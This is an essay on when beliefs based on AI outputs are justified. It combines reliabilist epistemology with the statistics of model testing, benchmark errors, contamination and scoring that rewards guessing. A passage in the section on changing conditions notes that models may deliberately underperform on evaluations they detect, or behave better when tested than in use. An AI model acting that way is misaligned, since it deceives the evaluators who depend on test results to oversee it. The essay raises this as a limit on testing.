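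Goldman also tried to explain the intuition away. He proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they regard as reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list contains processes similar to its source. Clairvoyance resembles other powers on the unreliable list, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even to readers who have just learned that his power never fails. Most people consider calculators reliable and fortune-tellers unreliable, but they probably disagree about chatbots. If Goldman's proposal is correct, they will also disagree about version 2, but the proposal doesn't settle who is right.

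Two papers criticize the examples themselves. *Knowledge and Reliability* argues that the famous counterexamples to reliabilism are ambiguous and fail to refute it on either reading. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* compares Truetemp with real people who acquired new perceptual faculties, and argues that Lehrer's sparse description of Truetemp leads readers to mistaken assumptions.

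The best evidence for externalism comes from ordinary perception. A small child sees a cup on the table and believes that it is there. She has never tested her eyesight and wouldn't know how to, yet her belief seems justified. If she first needed evidence that her eyes were reliable, she would have to get it by using her eyes or some other untested faculty. James van Cleve argues that theories that always require such evidence lead to scepticism about nearly everything. So reliability must sometimes be enough to justify a belief, even when the believer hasn't established it.

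Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that most people implicitly treat machine learning models the way they treat vision, which gives them knowledge even if they don't know what makes it reliable. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A child who misjudges where the cup is will soon find out by reaching for it, while a user who is wrong about a 12-digit number may never find out. The child also has to start with her senses, whereas the user already has senses, memory and a computer that could test the number in moments. Van Cleve's argument shows that people must trust *some* sources without evidence, but they can ask for evidence about a chatbot without becoming sceptics about everything.

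### From a clairvoyant to a chatbot user

The closest parallel to Norman would be an unlabelled box on a web page. Someone types in a number, the word "prime" appears, and they believe it with no idea how the page produced it. Even if the box runs a flawless primality test, they can't tell it from one that answers at random.

Most people who use AI systems know more about them than Norman knew about his clairvoyance. He had no experience of it and no testimony about it. Users know which company's model gave the answer, have often used it before, and have heard from other people what it does well. A typical user's situation is therefore some way from pure version 2.

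How strongly experience and testimony support trusting a system's answer depends on what they are about. A hundred good recipes are very weak evidence that a system is reliable about primes. A hundred unchecked answers about primes aren't a record of success either, since a system that was wrong half the time would have looked the same to the user. A friend who calls the model brilliant at mathematics may never have asked it about a prime. Unlike Norman, who had no evidence either way, most users also have some evidence against the system's reliability, because they have heard that chatbots can be confidently wrong.

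Smart and colleagues also borrow an example from Richard Feldman, in which an expert and a novice both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert recognises the bird but can't explain exactly how, and the novice guesses. They compare a well-trained bird classifier to the expert. That comparison seems fair, but the classifier's user is more like a third person who repeats what one of the two said without knowing whether it was the expert.

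An externalist can apply Sanford Goldberg's account of testimony to this third person. He holds that a hearer's justification depends partly on how reliable the speaker's own thinking is. If the speaker's reliability falls just short of what justification requires, the hearer's belief is unjustified too, even if the hearer handled the testimony perfectly well. The table applies the distinction between justified and blameless belief to all these cases.

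| Believer | Reliable process? | Good reasons to offer? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Truetemp | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Child looking at a cup | Yes | No | No |
| User in version 1 who has read the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| User in version 2 who would believe any output | Yes | No | Often |
| Buyer with the forged report | No | Yes, though misleading | No |

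Under simple reliabilism, justification depends on the entry in the "reliable process" column, and under internalism it depends on the entry in the "good reasons" column. The child and Truetemp have the same entries in both columns, so anyone who thinks only the child is justified needs some other difference between them, such as proper function.

### Computational reliabilism

Scientists face a version of this problem whenever they use a simulation too complex for anyone to follow. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* proposed computational reliabilism as an answer. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote its definition: if a person's belief about a simulation's results comes from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified. They also list its four sources of evidence for reliability, shown here with a program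 that tests primes:

- *Verification and validation methods.* People can check that the code carries out the mathematics correctly, and compare its results with a table of known primes.
- *Robustness analysis.* The answer shouldn't change when someone types the number with commas.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* The same method may have worked, or failed, in earlier programs.
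- *Expert knowledge.* Number theorists and programmers can judge whether the method suits numbers of this size.

The user in version 2 is justified under the definition alone, which doesn't depend on what the user knows. But Durán and Formanek also require people to give explicit reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and this user has none. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call the theory a hybrid of an externalist condition on the process and an internalist demand for reasons. They think the demand makes sense because the theory is meant to guide people deciding which systems to trust, and people can't act on a fact about reliability that they don't know.

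Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and replaces the four sources with three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and error handling. The second is scientific practice, which includes expert knowledge and whether the system uses established theories and concepts. The third is social and covers the debates in which scientists accept, limit or reject a system's results. In one example, a system called BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the debate helped establish which patients the system's suggestion could be trusted for.

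Durán calls this an externalist theory, but the indicators are external to the algorithm, in that people can find them without examining its inner workings, and not necessarily external to the believer. A user who trusts a model because of its published test results has an accessible reason, which is what internalists ask for.

Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a program's verdicts. One example is a program that Wu and Zhang developed using more than 1,850 photographs, and which they claimed could recognise criminals by their faces. To rule out that it had merely memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%, so its original accuracy evidently depended on some real pattern in them. But the program was not based on any theory of crime, and Durán denies that anyone could be justified in believing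 its verdicts, however accurate it was.

That is a surprising thing for a reliabilist to say, because a program that was right 95% of the time about the people it would meet in use would be a reliable process. The more defensible reading is that the missing theory is *evidence* that the accuracy won't last, and Durán does doubt that it would survive a larger and more varied set of faces. Version 2 also depends on which reading we choose. If the indicators are evidence of reliability, a system can be reliable before anyone has gathered them, and its user's belief can be justified. If scientific scrutiny is part of what makes a system reliable, a system that nobody has examined doesn't fully qualify, and the situation in version 2 can't occur. Durán's definition allows both readings, since it requires a reliable system to be right most of the time and also requires people to have built and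 maintained it in line with the indicators.

### Looking inside instead

The main alternative to this approach is *transparency*, which means justifying an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. The program LIME, for example, approximates another model's behaviour around a single case. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

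Durán objects that appealing to transparency is circular, because it tries to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it. Someone could find every facial measurement behind the verdict "criminal" and still have no reason to think that the measurements have anything to do with crime. In *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán also objects that transparency leads to a regress and to bootstrapping (using a source's own outputs as evidence that it is reliable). The regress arises with LIME, for example, because its explanation comes from a second algorithm. The user needs a reason to trust that algorithm, and would need one for any third algorithm used to explain the second.

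In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) had already defended reliabilism about medical AI on similar grounds. *Transparent AI*, a reply, had reservations of its own but welcomed their reliabilism as a timely addition to a debate that had focused on transparency.

The prime-number example shows that the circularity objection is too broad. Suppose the system runs a short program that divides the number by every prime up to its square root, and the user reads the program. The user can see from a theorem of arithmetic that a number which passes must be prime, so the justification is not circular. Inspecting the program works here because the user independently knows what a correct method looks like. In the face example there is no correct method to recognise, but inspection would still help, because someone who saw that the verdict depended on the curve of the mouth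 would have an excellent reason to reject it. Durán's objections are more convincing against explanations that only report which inputs mattered, which are often the only ones available for a large neural network.

### An instrument or an expert?

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither of two common comparisons, to trust in an instrument and to trust in an expert, explains what could justify trust in a model.

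Duede distinguishes two kinds of instrument. Some depend on a physical process that connects them to what they measure. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, and Galileo could rely on his telescope before anyone properly understood its optics. A user of such an instrument needs good reason to think that the connection exists, and needs to know the conditions under which it holds, but doesn't need a theory of it. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, follow a procedure based on known principles. It doesn't matter that nobody can check every step, because people know why the procedure works and when it applies. A neural network has no physical link to the facts it reports, and nobody knows which principles its learned procedure follows, if it follows any. (Duede doesn't think that a good test record fills the gap on its own, because models that score equally well on a test can behave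 very differently in use.)

With experts, the justification comes from their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and the proof has passed peer review. Those facts support the theorem only because somebody has the proof and has evaluated it. Duede is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its outputs, but says that nobody can access and evaluate them. He still thinks that trust in models can be justified, and that philosophers will need a new account of how.

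The argument works best for a model that prints only "prime". If the model runs a standard primality program, the program is an instrument of the second kind, and trust in its result needs no new account. A model that writes out a complete proof also avoids the objection about experts, because a proof is a good reason to believe a theorem wherever it came from, even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer. Such proofs have become much more common since 2022, and a checker can evaluate the ones that models now produce in Lean line by line. Duede's problem remains for answers without such a proof, including most medical predictions and much ordinary advice.

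### The user, the stakes and the certificate

Schmidt and Blatt think that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process. Beliefs belong to people, so the relevant process includes what the user does with the output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen shows the label "door, 100%". A novice takes this to mean the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows how such scores can mislead is more cautious. The same robot can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread a map that shows no radiation in a contaminated laboratory.

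Suppose a model is right about 95% of 12-digit numbers and 50% of 200-digit numbers, and two people each split their questions evenly between the two kinds. One believes every answer, and 72.5% of their beliefs are true. The other believes only the answers about 12-digit numbers, and 95% of their beliefs are true. The selective user seems to have the better way of forming beliefs, but the credulous user's belief about a given 12-digit number may be no worse, since it is equally likely to be true. If only similar questions count towards the success rate, as Buijsman proposed, both users have a 95% success rate for that number. The difference between them may then lie in how responsibly they form beliefs, rather than in whether this particular belief is justified.

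Schmidt and Blatt also hold that the required success rate rises with the stakes. They rely on a well-known pair of cases in which someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then. If missing a deadline would mean a small fine, many people will say that the person knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they are less willing to say so, although the person's memory is just as good. Some philosophers conclude that practical stakes affect knowledge itself, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this view is controversial and set out what follows if it is true.

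The prime-number example can be explained without it. Suppose an answer is 95% likely to be right and takes one minute to check. If a mistake would waste 10 minutes, relying on the answer wastes half a minute on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a mistake would waste 10,000 minutes, the average waste is 500 minutes, and the user should check. The belief is equally well supported in both cases, and only the sensible action changes. Smart and colleagues similarly separate epistemic from moral justification. They argue that a belief based on a reliable model may be justified, but that using the model for a high-stakes decision is not justified without adequate human safeguards.

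Most users can't assess a model themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt say that users need *certifiers*, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Developers would have to give the certifier a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This still requires some transparency, though users needn't understand what is disclosed. The certifier would also have to examine how people use the system and whether they are adequately trained.

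For the prime-number system, a useful certificate would include the model version and how often its "prime" answers are correct for 12-digit numbers. A user who read it would move from version 2 to version 1 without testing anything. If the certifier was careless and the system is unreliable, that user is blameless but, for a reliabilist, unjustified. If the certifier was careless but the system happens to be reliable, the user has a reliable source and a respectable reason to trust it, but the reason is correct only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock.

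### Reliable answers that nobody understands

Even with a trustworthy certificate, the user doesn't learn *why* the number is prime. Hila (2024) thinks this matters a great deal, and in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* distinguishes *reliabilist* justification, which comes from a dependable source, from *reflective* justification, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief true. Someone can accept that some infinities are larger than others because mathematicians say so, but only a person who follows the proof has reflective justification for it.

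Hila accepts that people have limited time and have to take most of their knowledge from others, so an engineer can properly use someone else's equation without following its proof. This works as long as people reason carefully in their own fields and check that their sources elsewhere are dependable. The user in version 2 does neither, so Hila would say that the user has neglected an epistemic duty, even though the answer came from a reliable source.

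According to Hila, language models pass on information that people have already reasoned through, without understanding why it is true. If people rely on models too readily, they may lose the incentive to learn and the habit of looking for evidence. Fewer people could then catch a model's mistakes, and the supply of well-reasoned human writing for training models would shrink. Hila offers no measurements of this effect and mentions that it might correct itself, because a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason. The worry is plausible for a student who never learns what a prime is because a chatbot always supplies the answer, but much less so for a mathematician who stopped doing long division years ago.

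Part of the argument is also out of date, because in 2026 AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, a result that people had not already worked out. But newer results also show how much reliabilist and reflective justification can differ. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is far too long to check by hand, so mathematicians who accept it rely on the program that checked it. That program is small enough for a person to read and understand.

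## Why a model's reliability is hard to establish

Nobody can read a large neural network the way a mathematician can read a short proof checker, so evidence of a model's reliability has to come mostly from tests. Suppose the prime-number system gets every number right in a test under ideal conditions. The test numbers are random and independent, they come from the same range as the numbers people ask about, the testers know the right answers, and the system will never change.

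### What a perfect score supports

If a system fails on a share p of questions, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that is wrong once in 100 answers will get through 100 tests about 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 tests is weak evidence that a system is any better than that. It will get through 300 tests only 4.9% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out "with 95% confidence" any failure rate that would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

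(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Wrong answers this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 60 operations without it, a surgeon can say only that its rate is probably below 5%, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

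One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting it back down to 1% takes about 470 tests in all. Showing that a system is unreliable takes far fewer tests. If it fails three of its first ten, the tester can stop, because a system with a 1% failure rate would do that badly in only about one of every 9,000 runs of ten tests.

A user who has just read "prime" needs to know the system's precision, meaning how often its "prime" answers are correct, so n in the formula must be the number of "prime" answers. Because primes are rare, a good system would have to test about 8,000 random 12-digit numbers to give 300 "prime" answers. This is easy because a computer can supply both the numbers and the right answers, but most subjects are harder to test.

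Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, where a failure is a harmful output. A perfect score on 520 prompts, the size of one public test, puts the failure rate below about 0.6%. But it hardly helps distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 times from one that fails once in 2,000. The better model would get a perfect score 77% of the time and the worse one 59%, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, a perfect score raises the probability of having the better one from 50% to only about 56%.

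Measuring a very low failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below some limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. The paper reduces the number of runs by identifying inputs that tend to cause failures, testing those more heavily, and then correcting the estimate for the extra testing. This cut the number of runs 156-fold in the best case, though most reductions were far smaller. The method works only if failures cluster and the testers have seen some of them, so it can't help much with a system that has not yet failed.

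### Repeated runs are not new questions

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but real test items are often related. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers object detection with laser sensors, applies the rule to independent "units", each of which may be a whole recorded sequence. For example, a thousand frames from one drive past the same parked lorry are not a thousand independent tests of whether the software can detect lorries.

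The same problem arises when testers ask a language model each question several times. Suppose a model answers each of 20 questions correctly 15 times. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, the 300 correct answers provide no more evidence about new questions than 20 would, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 14% instead of 1%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty for AI agents. An agent has some probability of succeeding at each task. If testers run M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

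v/M + q/(MN).

Here v measures how much the success probability varies across tasks, and q measures how unpredictable a single run is, on average. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

Their worked example simulates 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn at random. The average success rate across the 400 results was 48%. Treating these as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which would put the agent's success rate on such tasks between about 43% and 53%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which widens the range to 34% to 63%. By their formula, even an unlimited number of runs on 20 such tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points, whereas one run on each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5.

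Milletarì and Kundu also analyse the probability that an agent will succeed on every one of k attempts, which matters to someone who needs the same job done correctly every day. Testers have to calculate this probability for each task and then average the results. If an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another, its average success rate is 75%. Raising 75% to the fifth power gives a 24% chance of five successes in a row, but the true average is about 52%, because the agent never fails at the first task.

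The framework assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from the tasks people will actually set. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that people who build tests often choose tasks deliberately, and more runs can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

### When the answer key is wrong

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked questions from 15 well-known benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. One question from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, describes someone with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they have, but the official answer was 2. After the researchers corrected or removed such questions, the average number of errors per model on their SVAMP sample fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the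 test.

Some of the remaining errors were real and surprisingly basic. When asked how many six-seat buses a school would need for 4,422 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737 but then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar questions where the right answer was a prime number. Developers had tended to stop using such benchmarks once models scored about 95% because they assumed the other 5% was noise, so there was little reason to look for such a pattern.

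A faulty answer key also limits what a test can show about a good system. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong. A system that never makes a mistake will appear to fail about 15 times in 300 tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate will be about 8% instead of 1%. More questions from the same source won't help, because 5% of their answers will be wrong too.

Newer tests have the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers that had scored zero. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the official answer or the grading software for 148 of 152 apparent errors. In one case, the software rejected a model's answer of P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of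 the apparent errors made by the five most accurate models on a hard image-recognition test were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Such corrections can make models look too good. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong every time. They could therefore find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but would miss any errors that had been marked correct. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the corrected test kept only 116 of the original 202 questions. The new score may be somewhat too high, although the original was plainly too low.

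Vendrow and colleagues' method had a related limitation. They inspected a question only when at least one of several models disagreed with the official answer, so they would have missed any question where all the models agreed with a wrong official answer.

### Questions the model has already seen

A perfect score on a test with a faulty answer key would be suspicious. If the key wrongly says that a person with 14 bags has 2, a model that gives the same answer has probably either made the same mistake as the test's author or seen the official answer. Researchers call the second possibility *contamination*. Developers train models on text from the internet, where benchmarks circulate, so a model may have learned the answers to particular questions without being able to answer others like them.

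If a system has memorised 280 of 300 test questions, only the other 20 test how it handles new ones, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of 14% on its error rate for new questions. But testers rarely know which 280 to leave out. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label their test questions by risk of contamination, using clues such as how widely known the subject is. They stress that these labels can't show whether a model trained on a given question, and that nobody can prove a public test is absent from every model's training data.

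Testers can avoid the problem by writing new questions. This is easy for questions about 12-digit numbers, since there are 900 billion of them and a tester can pick one that has probably never appeared in print. But in history or medicine, a new question often has the same answer as an old one.

Reusing a test also inflates scores, even if no model has trained on it. As Grote and colleagues explain, the usual statistical guarantee holds only if the developer never uses the test data to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a system, each with a failure rate of 1%, and keeps the one that does best on 300 questions. Each version has a 4.9% chance of a perfect score, but if their failures are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Someone who sees only the chosen version's score will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below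 1%.

### When conditions change

Even a clean and secret test supports conclusions only about questions like the ones it contains. Suppose a system has passed 300 tests on 12-digit numbers, but one in ten of its users asks about a 200-digit number. Nobody has tested it on those, so it might get all of them wrong. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then about 11%, even though the bound for 12-digit numbers is still 1%.

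Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the reliability methods that engineers use for machines. They say that a claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They add that the evidence can go out of date, so when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, someone has to retest whatever the change affects. A developer who replaces a model every month and tests each new one on 300 fresh questions can never establish an upper bound below 1% on the failure rate, unless there is good reason to think that results for the old versions carry over.

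A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and a model that can do that could presumably also behave better under test than in ordinary use. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because if a model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that policy, and even thousands of them may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. This is a more serious worry for tests of whether a model obeys safety rules than for tests of arithmetic, where it's hard to see why a model would give right answers only when observed.

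### The fuel gauge

Many questions have no answer key. Nobody can look up whether a piece of career advice was sound, for example. Hiring experts to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use a model as the judge, sometimes the same model that gave the answers.

Philosophers have discussed an extreme version of this as the *bootstrapping problem*. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge although she has no evidence that it works. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that her gauge is very reliable, without ever having checked the tank itself.

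This is awkward for process reliabilism, and Vogel presented it as an objection to that view. If the gauge works, her beliefs about the fuel come from a reliable process and so are justified. Her beliefs about what the gauge says come from good eyesight. She then combines the two and generalises from many cases, which is normally a respectable way to reason. Yet she plainly has no more evidence about the gauge than when she started. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same difficulty affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable.

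In version 2 of the prime-number example, the system is reliable but nobody has established that it is. A user who reasoned like Roxanne could ask about 300 numbers, believe every answer, count each one as a success, and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. This reasoning would turn version 2 into version 1 even though the user had not tested any of the answers.

Roxanne's procedure would have approved any gauge, including one stuck at "full". Kaur makes the same point about safety tests, arguing that a result is no evidence either way if it is equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe. A reliabilist can therefore answer Vogel that consulting a gauge to approve that same gauge is an unreliable way to assess gauges, because it approves bad ones too. So Roxanne's belief that the gauge is reliable is unjustified even if her beliefs about the fuel are justified. Likewise, the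 user in version 2 may be justified in believing that a number is prime but not in believing that the system is good at primes.

A model's grading of its own answers is slightly better evidence of reliability than Roxanne's check, because the model may reject an answer it gave earlier. How strongly its approval supports an answer depends on whether the grader makes the same mistakes as the answerer. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and one grades the other by answering the same questions.

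| How their errors are related | They disagree on | Error rate someone would infer by assuming independence | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 10% | about 5% | 94.4% |
| Identical | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If the errors are independent, the tester can work out the error rate without an answer key, assuming the two models are equally accurate and right more often than not. With three independent models, the tester needn't assume equal accuracy. If the errors are identical, the models agree on everything, and the tester is in the same position as Roxanne.

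We can't safely assume that similar models make independent errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong estimate of how often they would all fail. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, since they are trained on much of the same text. The straightforward way to find out whether two models' errors are independent is to compare them on questions with known answers. A program that tests a number by division is a better check on a language model than a second language model is, because, like a dipstick in Roxanne's tank, it works separately from what it checks, and there is no reason its bugs should match the model's errors.

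### What a user can learn about one answer

Most users have no test results for the model and only one question to ask. They can repeat the question, ask the model how confident it is, or prompt it to assess its own knowledge before answering. All three methods rely on the same model the user is trying to check.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer corrects random errors but not consistent ones. It can also make matters worse. If a model gets a question wrong in 90% of runs, the majority answer from 11 runs will be wrong 99.97% of the time. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and is right in 90% of runs on the rest. A single answer is right 85.5% of the time, and taking the majority of many runs brings this close to 95% but no higher. The answers it always gets wrong also look the most reliable, because every run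 agrees on them.

Kim and colleagues found errors of this kind by varying the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. When asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, the model gpt-oss-20b, running with little reasoning, answered 12 instead of 24. About 82% of its failures on that type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. Another model repeatedly converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily in a question about ratios. When the researchers took a majority vote over more runs, the scattered errors disappeared and the rest became more concentrated on a few inputs, because voting can't remove an error that most runs share. They tested fairly small models, and a larger one would probably fail on different inputs.

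Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If a model answers "prime" in one run and "composite" in another for the same number, one of the answers must be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used repeated runs to look for unsafe responses, and found that models with similar scores after a few runs per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many. It also cites earlier studies in which consistency and correctness were only weakly related.

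A model's stated confidence helps only if it matches how often the model is right. To test this, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps. Meng and colleagues did this for nine small and medium-sized open models and found average gaps of 26 to 57 percentage points. Newer and larger models can do much better. But a user who sees "95% confident" still needs to know whether answers with that label have been right 95% of the time, and checking that requires an answer key.

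Answers that a model gives with equal confidence can differ in stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the internal states of 12 models to estimate how strongly each model supported a statement, and whether that support survived when they paired the statement with others the model had not rejected. They then challenged the models in conversation. Among statements with equal initial support, the less stable ones shifted more in 83% of the model and subject combinations tested. The same statements tended to be unusually unstable across models, which may reflect the statements or the method as much as the models. A user can also challenge a model's answer. If the model gives way at once, that is a reason for caution, but a model may also defend a mistake firmly.

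In self-questioning, a model assesses whether it has enough information before it answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested this method on 11 models with 817 questions about common misconceptions. The models listed the information each question required, scored their confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

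These figures show a real but weak signal. Each model declined about 100 questions, and Şenol classes 69% of those refusals as lost value because the model would have answered correctly. The other 31% avoided a wrong answer, well above the 13% expected from declining at random. But each model still gave about 73 wrong answers, so roughly two-thirds of the original errors remained. A model that has learned a misconception may well be confident about every item on its list.

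The user in version 2 can therefore learn something from all these methods, mainly when they point to a problem. Favourable results are harder to interpret, because ten matching answers, a stated confidence of 99% and a self-examination that finds no error may all come from the same faulty rule for recognising primes. They would then count as one piece of evidence instead of three.

### Acting on a weak bound

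Suppose a user takes 30 numbers that the system has called prime, checks them all by division, and finds no mistakes. If they are a fair sample of the system's "prime" answers, the user can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such answers are wrong. This is a weak upper limit, and the actual error rate may be lower. Someone who initially treated every error rate as equally likely should now expect the next "prime" answer to be right with probability 31/32, or about 97%. That estimate depends on their initial beliefs, so someone who had already heard bad reports of the system should put it lower.

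The user can then decide whether to check an answer by considering how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose checking takes one minute. At a failure rate of 3%, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about half an hour, and at 10%, if it would waste more than ten minutes. So if a mistake would waste only five minutes, the user can rely on the answer even if the failure rate is 10%, and if it would waste a day, they should check even if the rate is 3%. Between ten minutes and half an hour, the 30 tests aren't enough to determine whether checking is worthwhile, and a cautious user will check.

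A weak bound on the error rate matters less if every answer then goes through a good check. Without such a check, a user with one question faces at most a one in ten risk of a wrong answer, as far as the tests show, but a company that relies on 10,000 answers can't rule out several hundred mistakes.

"Established" is therefore a matter of degree, and most real users fall between versions 1 and 2. After checking thirty answers, this user can justifiably tell a colleague that the system is probably right about primes at least nine times in ten. They would need to check another 270 to say 99 times in 100, and they would have to start again if the developer replaced the model before they finished.

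## How scoring and training treat lucky correct answers

Developers mostly compare models by counting correct answers, as a user does when checking thirty answers about primes. A correct guess then gets the same score as a correct answer from a working primality test. This matters more because developers also use scores to choose which models to release, and use similar scores to train them, so scoring that ignores luck can change how a model answers later questions.

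### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On an ordinary test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining to answer is then never the best policy, because any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has an expected score above zero.

Suppose two models both know the answers to the same 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. One admits when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. The honest model scores 60. The guessing model gets about half of the other 40 right and scores about 80, so it ranks higher. It also gives about 20 wrong answers, which look just like its right ones.

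A guess is less likely to succeed when there are more possible answers, but under ordinary scoring it still can't lose points. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, while declining to answer has none.

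"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know.

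A year later, Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) made the same complaint about four older benchmarks that are still used in rankings. Ravikumar also cites an index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, so the other 33 must have given at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

### When a penalty makes guessing unprofitable

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

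p − k(1 − p).

This is at least zero when p(1 + k) ≥ k, or

p ≥ k/(k + 1).

With k = 1, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 80% with k = 4 and 90% with k = 9. Ordinary accuracy uses k = 0, so any chance of being right is enough.

Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. If people want answers only when the model is more than t confident, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. They propose stating the threshold in each question. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right can then do well at every threshold, by answering more questions when the threshold is low and fewer when it is high. If the test doesn't state the penalty, developers have to guess how cautious their models should be.

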